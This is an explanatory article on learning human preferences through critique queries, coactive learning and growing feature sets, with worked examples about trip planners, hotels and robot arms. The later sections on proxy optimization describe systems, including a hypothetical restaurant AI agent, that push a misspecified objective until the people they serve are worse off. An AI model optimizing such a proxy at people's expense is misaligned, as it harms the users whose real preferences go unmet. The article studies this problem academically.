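# Learning preferences by asking for reasons: critique queries and growing feature sets

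## Utilities, features and the question "why?"

Preference elicitation is the task of learning what a person wants by asking them questions. Shopping sites and travel planners use it to decide what to recommend. Reward learning, a closely related task in robotics and language-model research, uses human input to infer the score that a machine should maximize. Most systems of both kinds describe every option by a fixed list of measurable properties, then learn how much the person cares about each one. A critique query asks the person why one option is better than another, and the learner (the program that models the person's taste) can then add the reason to the list as a new property.

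Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2017), in *Coactive Critiquing*, illustrate the idea with a trip to New York. A planning program proposes a visit to Central Park, and the traveller answers, "I'd rather visit the MoMA than Central Park" (the Museum of Modern Art). The program now has evidence that the traveller prefers the museum on this trip, but very little evidence about a trip to Chicago, or to New York in July. The traveller may love modern art, dislike crowds, or have already seen the park. Suppose the program asks for the reason and the traveller replies, "I prefer indoor activities during winter." This rules out most of those explanations. The answer also applies to cities the traveller has never mentioned, and it gives no reason to replace parks with museums in summer.

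### Scoring an option

An option is anything the system might propose, such as a film, a day in New York or a path for a robot's arm. The most direct record of someone's taste would state which option they prefer in every pair. Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2018) point out in *Constructive Preference Elicitation* that this record needs c² entries for c options. For 1,000 trips, that is a million entries. A trip planner may also have no finished catalogue, because it assembles each trip from parts.

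A utility function is more compact. It gives each option x a number u(x), which is higher for options the person likes better. It can exist only if the preferences do not form a cycle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function, because u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A) is impossible.

The learner needs features to compute the number. A feature is a function that gives an option a number, such as its price, or 1 if it is indoors and 0 if not. Features can differ from the parts that make up the option. Dragone and colleagues give the example of a car. The seller's system works with engines and tyres, but most buyers have no opinion about a particular engine. They care about speed and fuel consumption, which depend on the parts.

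Write φ(x) for the list of an option's feature values, and w for a list of weights, one per feature. A weight expresses how much the person cares about a feature, and its sign expresses whether more of it is good or bad. A linear utility is the weighted sum:

u(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Suppose the New York planner has three features and the weights below. The numbers are invented.

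| | Hours of sightseeing | Ticket price, in tens of dollars | Hours of travel | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | |
| Central Park | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 |
| MoMA | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 |

The planner proposes the option with the highest utility, which here is Central Park.

A weighted sum can capture more of human taste than it may seem to, because it is linear only in its features, and a feature can be any function that the system can compute. Take someone who likes visits of about three hours and dislikes both shorter and longer ones. No weight on "hours" can reproduce that, because the score would only rise or only fall as the visit got longer. If the learner has the feature "distance from three hours", one negative weight is enough. Teso and colleagues treat the traveller's remark about winter in the same way, turning it into a conjunction,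 a feature that indicates whether the season is winter and the trip includes an indoor activity. With the right features, a linear model can express any preference that has a utility function, since the person's utility could itself be the only feature, with a weight of 1. Nobody could build that feature in advance, but the example shows that the limits of a linear model come from its features and not from the addition.

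Linear utilities are still in use. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, score a robot arm's movement by a weighted sum of quantities such as its distance from a laptop and the tilt of the cup it carries. They note that a designer can write the features by hand, train them from data or extract them from a language model. For chatbots, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *FaST* (2025) describe systems that give each user personal weights over a shared set of scoring functions. In *FaST*, those weights are the only part of the reward model that the system has to learn for each user.

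An experiment by Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), suggests how much depends on the features. They simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Their model learned its features from many such users' rankings, each labelled with the user who made it. It then needed only new weights for each new user, and after ten ranked examples it predicted that user's choices correctly about 70% of the time. A second model also fitted weights to each new user, but its features were learned without the labels, and it did about as well as a model that made no adjustment for the user. The simulated users' tastes were linear by design, so the 70% should not be applied to real people. The gap between the two models is more informative because both could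 adjust their weights, but only the first had features that made the adjustment useful.

### From a preference to a constraint

The learner does not know w, and asking for it directly would not get far. Few people could state their weight on travel time. As Dragone and colleagues observe, people are more confident in judging that they prefer one thing to another than in saying by how much. So the learner collects preferences and works backwards. If a person prefers one option to another, then u(better) > u(worse). Putting in the linear utility and moving everything to one side gives

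w·(φ(better) − φ(worse)) > 0.

Each preference is a constraint on the weights. If every possible set of weights is a point in space, a preference divides that space with a flat surface through the origin, and the learner discards one half. After many preferences, a narrow cone of candidates remains, and the weights inside it rank most options alike. The cone's tip stays at the origin because multiplying all the weights by ten changes no ranking, so comparisons can never determine the absolute size of a utility.

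Only the differences between the two options enter the formula. If both visits last three hours, the preference carries no information about the weight on hours. To learn about a feature's weight, a learner therefore has to show or obtain a pair of options that differ in that feature.

Because people also make mistakes, many learners replace the strict condition with a probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard choice in reward learning, the probability that a person picks A over B is 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))). In the table, Central Park's utility is 1.5 higher than the MoMA's. If those weights were right, the traveller would pick the park about 82% of the time. Choosing the museum would be evidence against the weights but wouldn't rule them out.

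### Four kinds of question

A comparison query shows the person two options and asks which is better. An improvement query shows one option and asks the person to change it into one they like at least slightly better. A feature query asks which of the learner's existing features best explains a preference. A critique query asks an open-ended question about why one option is better than another.

Comparisons and improvements both produce constraints of the form above. The program picks both options in a comparison, while the person supplies the second one in an improvement, as the traveller did with the MoMA. Improvement queries belong to coactive learning, a method that uses such changes to learn weights over a fixed feature set. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) introduced it in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. The improved option need not be the best one. If a site recommends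 film A and the customer rents film B, then the customer prefers B to A, though the catalogue may contain a better film than either.

The person may not notice the question. When someone clicks on the second and fourth results of a web search, a ranking with those two on top would probably have served them better. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this inference on the recorded searches of 16 students, using relevance judgments from human assessors. The ranking rebuilt from the clicks was better than the original for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the remaining queries, the clicks implied no change to the ranking.

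Neither kind of question asks for a reason. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) added that step for driving styles. People watched two simulated drives, chose one, and named the feature most responsible for their choice. They picked from the seven features that the learner already used, including the car's speed and its distance from other cars. Their answers help the learner estimate the weights on those seven features. But a passenger who objected to hard braking would not have found it on the list, and could only have picked the closest feature or, in another version, answered "I don't know".

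A critique query asks a person for a reason without giving them a list to choose from. Their reason, called a critique, acts as a constraint that any option satisfies or violates, fully or by degree. Once a program can compute that degree for every option, the critique is a feature like any other. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), "critique" instead means a person's evaluation of a single behaviour, with no reason required. In recommender systems, which have worked with critiques since the 1980s, it usually means a remark such as "this trip is too expensive" that narrows down the options.

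### What the weights cannot express

In the table above, Central Park and the MoMA differ only in price, by three units. When the traveller swaps one for the other, the constraint becomes 3 × (weight on price) > 0. Only a positive weight on price satisfies this, which would mean that the traveller enjoys paying more, and a planner using that weight would start to favour expensive tickets.

The traveller's reason gives a fourth feature, equal to 1 for an indoor visit in winter and 0 otherwise. The constraint becomes 3 × (weight on price) + (weight on indoor-in-winter) > 0. The price weight can stay at −0.5 as long as the new weight is above 1.5. With a new weight of 2, the MoMA scores 2.5 in January against 2 for Central Park. In July the new feature is 0 for both, and Central Park again scores higher, 2 against 0.5.

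The planner at first had a missing feature, something the person cares about that the learner's feature set cannot express. A property can be absent from the list without being missing in this sense. Teso and colleagues tested their method on a trip planner that starts with 25 features: the time spent in each of ten towns and on each of 15 activities. The cost of lodging is not among them, but if that cost is nights multiplied by a nightly rate, the learner can account for it by giving expensive towns a lower weight, so it is not a missing feature.

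Adding up a fixed score for each day in a town cannot capture a taste for variety. Suppose that, activities aside, each day in town A adds a to the score and each day in town B adds b. Ten days in A score 10a, and ten days in B score 10b. Five days in each score 5a + 5b, which is exactly halfway between the two. No values of a and b put the mixed trip above both of the others, however many questions the planner asks. The planner needs a feature such as the number of different towns, which is one of the features it could acquire in the test.

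The remedy is different when the learner has the feature and lacks only a clear weight for it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup while paying little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. The robot already measures that distance, but the lesson doesn't show whether it matters, so the feature is underspecified. More demonstrations or comparisons that focus on the laptop can settle its weight. When a feature is missing, more data of the same kind can leave the learner just as wrong. Standard methods may also give no warning, because, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, they compare their hypotheses with one another without checking whether any of them is correct.

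Teso and colleagues address this problem with coactive critiquing, which adds critique queries to coactive learning. The program proposes an option and the person improves it. In some rounds the program also asks why the improved version is better, and it adds the reply to its feature set as a new feature with its own weight. The method relies heavily on the assumptions that an existing interface can translate the person's words into a constraint a program can evaluate, and that the person can name at least one reason that accounts for a significant part of the difference between two options. Barreto and colleagues are less hopeful. They start from the view that people often cannot fully articulate why they prefer one thing to another, so their system asks only for rankings.

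## What goes wrong when the feature set is fixed

How much a stated reason can fix depends on what information the system already has about its options. The system may have the right attributes but never have combined them. It may store the necessary data but have no feature that uses them. Or its records may not include the relevant attribute at all.

### Three kinds of gap

The traveller who likes indoor visits only in winter has a preference that depends on two features together. Suppose a planner has one feature for indoor visits, with weight a, and another for winter, with weight b. In January an indoor visit scores a + b and an outdoor visit scores b. In July an indoor visit scores a and an outdoor visit scores 0. The difference is a in both months, so the planner can rank indoor visits higher all year or not at all. The traveller's remark is enough to build the missing indoor-in-winter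 feature, because the planner already has features for indoor visits and for winter.

An unused attribute is one that the system could compute from its raw description of an option (everything it stores about that option) but doesn't. For example, a trip plan lists the towns on the route, so a program can count the different towns even if no feature does so yet. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give an example from robotics. A person pushes a robot's arm because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot takes the table into account to avoid hitting it, but distance from the table is not on its list of things a person might care about. When an attribute is unused, a stated reason identifies what to compute, but someone still has to write the function. That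 is easy for a count of towns and harder for a request such as "be careful with fragile things".

No function can compute an attribute that the data doesn't record. If a booking site stores only each hotel's price and location, no calculation can separate a quiet hotel from a noisy one with the same entries. A guest who says "I couldn't sleep" tells the site what to find out, but the site then has to measure the noise or ask its guests. A stand-in such as distance from the nearest main road may help, but it won't account for noise from a bar downstairs. Whether an attribute is unrecorded or only unused also depends on technology, because guest reviews that mention noise become usable data once a program can read them.

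### When quiet looks like distance

As the swap to the MoMA showed, a missing feature also corrupts the weights on the features the learner has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traveller's true weights are +4 for a quiet hotel, −0.5 for every ten dollars of price and −0.2 for every kilometre from the centre. The learner has features only for price and distance. It learns from the traveller's comparisons of four hotels in one city, then proposes one in another.

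| Hotel | Price, in tens of dollars | Kilometres from centre | Quiet | Traveller's utility | Learner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First city: Station | 10 | 1 | no | −5.2 | −4.6 |
| First city: Market | 8 | 2 | no | −4.4 | −3.2 |
| First city: Park | 10 | 6 | yes | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| First city: Hill | 12 | 8 | yes | −3.6 | −2.8 |
| Second city: Canal | 10 | 1 | yes | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| Second city: Airport | 10 | 9 | no | −6.8 | −1.4 |

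The quiet hotels in the first city happen to be far out. The Park and the Station cost the same, so the learner has to give distance a positive weight to account for a preference for the Park. The last column uses −0.5 for price and +0.4 for distance, and with these weights the learner ranks all four hotels as the traveller does. The traveller has made no mistakes, and further comparisons of these hotels would not correct the weights. A separability test, which checks whether any weights agree with every answer so far, would not detect that these are wrong.

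In the second city the learner proposes the Airport, which is 5.6 units worse than the Canal. If the traveller objects, the new comparison requires a negative weight on distance, while the Park and the Station still require a positive one. This is the first contradiction among the answers. If someone had asked in the first city why the Park was better, the answer "it's quiet" would have revealed the problem before the trip, although the learner could have used that answer only if it had data on noise.

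Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and it also affects more complex models. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examines distractor features, which correlate with the reward in the training data but don't cause it. These features made the behaviour produced by the learned reward differ much more from the behaviour in that data.

Real answers also contain mistakes, which makes the contradiction harder to interpret. A learner that allows for mistakes could treat the complaint about the Airport as one. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their robot, which estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains what a person does. If some hypothesis explains the input fairly well, the robot can confuse a gap in its hypotheses with slight noise. A richer set of hypotheses makes this confusion more likely, because one of them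 will usually fit any single input. It then takes a lot of varied input to show that none of them fits everything.

### Why optimization makes omission worse than noise

A system that searches thousands of options and proposes the highest-scoring one will tend to pick an option whose score is too high. How much this matters depends on what causes the scoring errors.

Suppose each score is the true utility plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Among 100 options, the one with the highest score has a true utility about 1.8 standard deviations above average, while the best option is about 2.5 above. Among 10,000 options, the figures are about 2.7 and 3.9. The errors reduce the gain from searching, but searching more options still tends to find a better one.

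This reassurance depends on the errors having thin tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of heavy optimization depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. When the tail is long, optimizing the measure further can be useless for the goal or even harm it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the measure gradually stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum.

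Omitting an attribute from the score can do harm even without a rare, enormous error, because the omitted attribute often needs the same resources as the scored ones. A hotel that pays for thick walls has less money for low prices or a central site. Among hotels with equal budgets, the ones with the best price and location have probably saved on something else. A stronger search finds more of these hotels, even if its weights on price and distance are correct.

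*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this trade-off. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine optimizes a proxy objective that includes only some of them. The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, and the proxy does the same for the attributes it includes. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. Resource use also rises with every attribute and can't exceed a fixed limit. The machine keeps improving the proxy until it reaches or converges to the highest value that limit allows.

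If this process settles in one state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on an included attribute would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

That may still be a good outcome if the included attributes gain enough. The main theorem therefore requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either infeasible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee can fail for at least one incomplete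 proxy.

One example is a system that ranks online content. The designer cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their squares can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

In a simplified version where no quantity can go below zero, the best state has 5 units of each quantity, for a utility of 20. The proxy is highest with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a utility of 14.1. A system that starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being has a utility of 16, so fully optimizing the proxy leaves the designer worse off than doing nothing.

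Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that whether optimizing a proxy does harm depends heavily on how low the features' values can go. In one of his examples, a person values the sum of happiness and beauty, but the proxy includes only happiness. Optimization ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worse for the person than starting with 3 units of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. The theorem shows that optimization would do harm if beauty could fall far enough, but perhaps it can't.

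Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although proxies can clearly do damage when there is a limit to how bad things can get. His alternative condition is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. This holds for someone who sleeps tolerably well and would not accept the noisiest possible room for any saving in price or distance. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves them worse off than they started.

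An omission can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, two attributes take the same resources to increase, one is worth twice as much to the person, and the proxy includes only the more valuable one. Maximizing the proxy also maximizes true utility. All these results concern the end of the process and don't establish how soon the harm begins. A site that chooses among a few existing hotels can also do less damage than a system that can design new ones.

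The danger remains even when a proxy includes every attribute the person cares about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such proxies when they trade the attributes off differently than the person would. In one example, a restaurant's AI agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but can still end up sacrificing satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper proves that harmful proxies of this kind exist whenever some efficient state (one in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse) is bad for the person. It does not estimate how often training would produce one. A learner that asks for reasons can therefore add the right feature and still make a poor proposal if its weights are badly wrong.

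Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two theoretical remedies. The machine can hold the omitted attributes constant, or the person can revise the proxy as the situation changes. For the second, they show that a proxy containing the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources they use, guarantees some improvement near the present state. The guarantee assumes that the machine wastes no resources, and the person has to revise the proxy before the machine moves too far. Neth replies that choosing those attributes requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that people use proxies because they cannot do this. He suggests, more modestly, stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy.

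Critique queries fit this more modest approach. A person who cannot list everything they value may still be able to say what is wrong with a particular hotel. But if nobody has recorded how noisy the hotels are, the new proxy cannot include noise either.

A system can also limit how hard it optimizes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that the gain in true reward over a system's existing behaviour is at least the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from that behaviour. Sometimes no change in behaviour raises this lower bound above zero, in which case optimizing the bound prevents harm but doesn't guarantee any improvement.

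### Listing every combination in advance

The number of feature combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, which makes it hard to avoid questions about reasons by giving the learner every combination at the start. With 25 true-or-false features, there are 300 pairs, such as "indoor and winter", and 2,300 triples. Conjunctions of every size, including single features, number 2²⁵ − 1, or 33,554,431. If each condition can also be negated, as in "indoor and not winter", the total is 3²⁵ − 1, about 847 billion.

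The negated versions are unnecessary. "Indoor and not winter" equals "indoor" minus "indoor and winter", so a learner can express it with two ordinary weights. The 33.5 million plain conjunctions can express any utility that depends only on the 25 features, apart from a constant that doesn't affect rankings, so the list isn't missing any combination the learner needs.

But the learner then has to estimate 33.5 million weights from one person's answers. Teso and colleagues reject this approach partly because it makes learning harder and requires more computation. Their trip planner would need an even longer list. Its 25 initial features measure amounts of time, so each condition would also need a threshold, such as "at least two days in this town".

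A shorter list, with only the single features and all their pairs, is easier to defend. It has 325 entries, including the winter rule. A designer who expects most tastes to involve at most two conditions could reasonably start with it, especially when using a method that sets most weights to zero. A designer could also use a method that builds conjunctions only when they are needed to fit the data. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2010 method that does this, but a designer must still supply the component features.

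For Teso and colleagues, the more important objection is that such a list cannot include a criterion missing from the features used to build it. If two hotels have the same values on all 25 features, they also have the same values on all 33.5 million conjunctions, so the learner must give them equal scores even if one of them is beside a nightclub.

### Learning a reward from raw data

The other option is to use no list of features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to score a robot's movements directly from its state, such as the positions of its joints and nearby objects. The network learns to score a person's demonstrations and corrections higher than similar movements. They argue that robots will face tasks that no designer expected, and that people should not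 have to engineer new features for each one. The network can still use known features as extra inputs.

In principle, such a network can discover both missing combinations and unused attributes, but many scoring functions fit the same evidence. Suppose a person guides a cup around a laptop, perhaps to protect the laptop. A network could learn to reward avoiding the laptop, but it could also learn to reward the curved path, or keeping the cup upright if the person happened to do so. Only varied examples can rule out the wrong explanations. If the network learns a wrong one, it may do well on movements like those it has seen and badly elsewhere, as the hotel learner did in the second city.

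Bobu and colleagues measured the problem on a robot arm. In each of three tasks, the true reward depended on one feature the robot knew and one it lacked, such as distance from a laptop. One learner was a neural network that received the known features along with 27 numbers describing the raw state, and it trained on up to ten expert demonstrations. The other learner first learned the missing feature from examples in which a person moved the arm from where the feature was strong to where it was weak. It then learned the feature weights from corrections.

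The second learner's reward was closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested. Its error fell steadily with more examples, while the network's did not. The network's results also varied much more depending on which demonstrations it received. The network did worse even though its demonstrations contained about twice as many recorded states as the feature examples.

In a further test, both learners started without any features. When the reward depended only on height above the table, the network eventually learned it well. With two or three features, it did worse than the learner that was taught each feature separately, even with 20 or 30 demonstrations. That is little data for a neural network, and Bobu and colleagues accept that more might remove the disadvantage, though the person would have to do more work. The experiments therefore show a drawback of learning everything at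 once from one teacher, but they do not establish a limit on what networks can learn.

Large-scale training can shift much of that work to other people, as in the Google DeepMind experiment that learned features from many simulated users. But those users all cared about the same properties of a text, so the experiment is not evidence about a person whose main concern nobody else shares. For that person, the learned features may be just another fixed list. A language model can also propose new features, which may take less effort than learning them from examples.

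In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that data alone will not be enough to make a fixed objective safe for very capable systems, because that would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their argument covers objectives defined over outcomes, including those a neural network learns from human choices. It is theoretical and depends on several conditions, including that pursuing an arbitrary objective competently is much worse than acting without any information. Under the same conditions, a system with suitably limited capabilities can still produce valuable outcomes from an imperfect objective.

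## How coactive critiquing adds a reason to the model

Coactive critiquing adjusts its weights the same way coactive learning does, and it asks for a reason only when the current features cannot account for the person's answers.

### Learning from improvements

Coactive learning proceeds in rounds. In each one, the learner receives a context, such as a search query or the month of a trip, and proposes the option that scores highest under its current weights. The person returns a version they like better. Shivaswamy and Joachims call their basic algorithm the preference perceptron. If x is the proposed option and x̄ the improved one, the learner changes its weights by the difference in their features:

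new w = w + φ(x̄) − φ(x)

Suppose the learner proposes a trip with three hours of travel, and the person changes only the travel time, to one hour. The difference is −2 for travel time and 0 for every other feature, so the weight on travel time falls by 2 and the other weights don't change.

This step always raises the improved option's score relative to the proposal's. Let d = φ(x̄) − φ(x). The improved option's lead goes from w·d to w·d + d·d, and d·d is a sum of squares. In the example, the lead grows by 4. If the learner had scored the proposal 10 points higher than the improved option, the person would need to make the same correction three times to reverse the order.

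The weights improve faster when the person makes larger improvements to the proposals. Proposing an option that isn't the person's best loses some utility, and Shivaswamy and Joachims use a number α between 0 and 1 for the minimum fraction of that loss that each improvement recovers. If the best trip is worth 10 to the person and the learner proposes one worth 4, then α = 0.1 requires an improved trip worth at least 4.6. The learner does not need α as an input. If the person meets this standard in every round, the average regret (the average utility lost per round) shrinks towards zero.

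A bad proposal doesn't seem to spoil the feedback, at least in web search. In the experiment with 16 students, about a third received Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third received them with the first two swapped. The rankings rebuilt from their clicks were still reliably better than the ones they had seen.

In *Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) contrast coactive learning with two bandit problems. In a standard bandit problem, a program tries one option and observes its numerical value. In a dueling bandit problem, it tries two and observes which is better. In coactive learning, the person supplies the second option, which helps when there are too many options for the program to find good ones by chance.

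### The algorithm, step by step

Teso and colleagues start with a default set of features, which might come from a domain expert or a questionnaire. All the weights start at zero, and the record of preferences starts empty. Each round has six steps.

1. The learner proposes the option x with the highest score under the current features and weights.
2. The person improves it to x̄.
3. The learner adds the pair (x, x̄) to its record.
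4. The learner applies the separability test to the record, and decides to ask for a reason if no weights fit every pair.
5. If it asks, the person explains why x̄ is better than x, and an interface turns the reply into a critique ρ. The learner appends ρ(x) to the features and a zero to the weights.
6. The learner applies the coactive update, w + φ(x̄) − φ(x), where φ now includes the critique if there is one.

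Because the new weight starts at zero, adding the feature doesn't change any option's score. Step 6 then updates the weight using the comparison the person has just explained. This update also gives the weight the correct sign. If the person says "it's less crowded" and ρ measures crowding, the improved option has the lower value of ρ, so the weight becomes negative.

The update treats the stated reason like any other difference between the two options. In the earlier New York example, the planner had a weight of −0.5 on price when the traveller swapped Central Park for the MoMA, which cost three units more. After "indoor in winter" is added as a feature, one update raises its weight from 0 to 1, but also raises the price weight from −0.5 to 2.5. The planner now favours expensive tickets, even though the traveller has explained that price was not the reason for the swap. The explanation alone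 does not prevent this error, but the new feature makes it possible to correct, and later improvements towards cheaper trips will bring the price weight back down.

Dragone and colleagues describe an alternative that refits the weights to all the pairs collected so far after every answer. The perceptron step uses only the latest pair, so it is trivial to compute but less robust when the answers are inconsistent. Coactive critiquing uses the older pairs only to decide when to ask for a critique.

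### What the person has to be able to say

The method assumes that users can name one critique that accounts for a significant part of the difference between two options, an assumption Teso and colleagues call "local rationality". Users do not need to list everything they care about.

The contribution of a feature has an exact definition. If the person's true weight on feature i is wᵢ*, then

cᵢ = wᵢ* × (φᵢ(x̄) − φᵢ(x)).

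The contributions of all the features add up to the utility gained by the improvement. Ideally the person names the feature that contributes most, but the method also works if they name one that contributes less. A feature that has the same value in both options contributes nothing, however much it matters to the person.

One reason to ask at specific moments is that people often discover their criteria while looking at concrete options. The mathematics simplifies this by fixing the person's utility from the start, so a criterion the traveller has only just discovered counts as one the learner was missing all along.

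### A traveller who goes indoors in winter

A small example shows the algorithm at work. A traveller chooses between an indoor and an outdoor visit, and the learner is told the season in each round. The traveller's true utility is

−1 × indoor + 2 × (winter and indoor).

An outdoor visit is always worth 0. An indoor visit is worth −1 in summer and 1 in winter, so the traveller prefers outdoor visits in summer and indoor visits in winter. The learner starts with "indoor" as its only feature, and whenever two options tie, it proposes the wrong one.

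| Round | Season | Learner's score for indoor | Proposal | Traveller's improvement | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summer | 0 | Indoor | Outdoor | −1 |
| 2 | Winter | −1 | Outdoor | Indoor | (0, 1) |
| 3 | Summer | 0 | Indoor | Outdoor | (−1, 1) |
| 4 | Winter | 0 | Outdoor | Indoor | (0, 2) |
| 5 | Summer | 0 | Indoor | Outdoor | (−1, 2) |

The first round requires a negative weight on "indoor" and the second requires a positive one, so the separability test fails and the learner asks why the indoor visit is better. The traveller says "I like being indoors in winter", because "winter and indoor" contributes 2 to the improvement while "indoor" contributes −1. The learner adds that feature with a weight of zero, making the weights (−1, 0). Both features are 1 for the indoor visit and 0 for the outdoor one, so the update adds 1 to each weight, giving (0, 1).

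The test now passes, because weights such as (−1, 2) agree with both preferences. The learner asks no more questions, but it makes three more mistakes before it reaches weights that work. At (−1, 2), an indoor visit scores −1 in summer and 1 in winter, which is right in both seasons. These weights match the true ones by coincidence, because the example uses round numbers. Any negative weight on "indoor" would work if the weight on "winter and indoor" were large enough to outweigh it.

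Most of those later mistakes come from the update, not from a lack of information. If the learner refitted its weights after the second round, choosing the smallest weights that put each preferred visit at least one point ahead, it would arrive at (−1, 2) immediately.

### The same rounds in reverse

Suppose the winter trip comes first. The learner proposes an outdoor visit, the traveller changes it to an indoor one, and the weight on "indoor" becomes 1. In summer the learner proposes an indoor visit and the traveller goes outside. The record is contradictory again, so the learner asks why the outdoor visit is better.

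The traveller's tastes are the same as before, but the traveller no longer gives the useful answer. Both visits are in summer, so "winter and indoor" is 0 for each and contributes nothing. The whole difference comes from "indoor", which contributes −1 × (0 − 1) = 1. The traveller says "because it's outdoors", which is true but gives the learner no new information. Local rationality still holds, since the stated reason accounts for all of the difference, but it guarantees only that the reason is relevant, not that it is new to the learner.

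If the learner discards the duplicate, the update returns the weight on "indoor" to 0, and the record remains contradictory. The next winter trip produces another mistake and another question. This time the traveller mentions winter, and the learner adds the missing feature. If the seasons keep alternating, the weights end up at (−1, 2) as before, but after seven mistakes and two questions instead of five mistakes and one question. One wasted question is a small burden, but a person with many criteria might have to answer many of them.

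The result also depends on how the traveller divides up their own reasons. The same utility can be written as

−1 × (summer and indoor) + 1 × (winter and indoor).

This gives every visit the same value as before, so no sequence of choices could distinguish the two versions. But a traveller who thinks in these terms would answer the summer question with "I don't like being indoors in summer". That answer adds a new feature which, together with "indoor", is enough to represent the traveller's taste. With it, the learner makes five mistakes and asks one question in the reversed run. A real traveller might say "it's too sunny to be inside", which also points to the season. How much the learner gains from asking therefore depends on which reason the person gives, as well as on their preferences and honesty.

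A different question could also help. The contradiction involves two comparisons, and the published algorithm asks only about the newer one. The learner could ask about the earlier winter trip, or ask the traveller why they chose to be inside in January but outside in July. Asking about both trips draws the traveller's attention to what changed between them, which the learner's features fail to capture.

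### When a solver builds the options

Teso and colleagues designed the method partly for constructive preference elicitation, in which the system assembles an option from components instead of choosing one from a catalogue. A trip, a computer or a room layout can have too many versions for a program to list. Constraints, such as a budget or the need to keep a doorway clear, define which versions are allowed, and a constraint solver searches these for the one with the highest utility under the current weights.

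In this setting, a critique has to give a number for each finished option and also be written into the solver's problem. These problems are often mixed-integer linear programs, where features and constraints have to be linear in the choices that make up the option. A conjunction is easy to include. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a third 0-or-1 variable z can represent "both a and b" with the constraints z ≤ a, z ≤ b and z ≥ a + b − 1. Reasons that involve areas or angles are harder. A program can easily measure the floor area between some tables in a given layout, but a solver may take much longer to find the best layout when that feature is included.

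Dragone and colleagues tested coactive learning without critiques on arranging tables in a room. The features included the largest and smallest distances between tables and the number of tables of each size. With 20 simulated users, average regret fell to 0.04 within about 50 rounds for rooms with six, eight or ten tables. In a separate demonstration, the system began with random layouts and gradually learned to put small tables along the walls for a simulated café owner and to arrange desks neatly for an office. But the solver became too slow for live interaction in the larger rooms. Stopping it early kept the time manageable but made the layouts slightly to moderately worse.

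Constructive tasks can also use queries that ask people to choose from a set instead of improving a suggestion. In another test that Dragone and colleagues report, a system built small sets of computers and asked simulated buyers to pick the best from each. It took 50 to 70 questions on average to find a computer only 10% worse than the best of more than 700,000. To handle many features, the method pushes most weights towards zero, assuming that buyers care strongly about a few features and hardly at all about the rest.

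Later work from the group made the questions easier to answer. Improving a whole week's plan is a lot to ask, so *Decomposition Strategies for Constructive Preference Elicitation* (Dragone, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) lets the person improve one part at a time. In one simulated task, the user adjusts a single day of a training plan with 35 time slots. In another, the user furnishes one room of a 15-room hotel while the rest stays fixed, and a summary such as the share of the budget already spent can stand in for the other rooms. Regret in the hotel task fell by a factor of ten in around 100 rounds. The guarantee is weaker than for whole options, because the method approaches a plan that no change to a single part can improve, but changing two parts together might still produce a better one.

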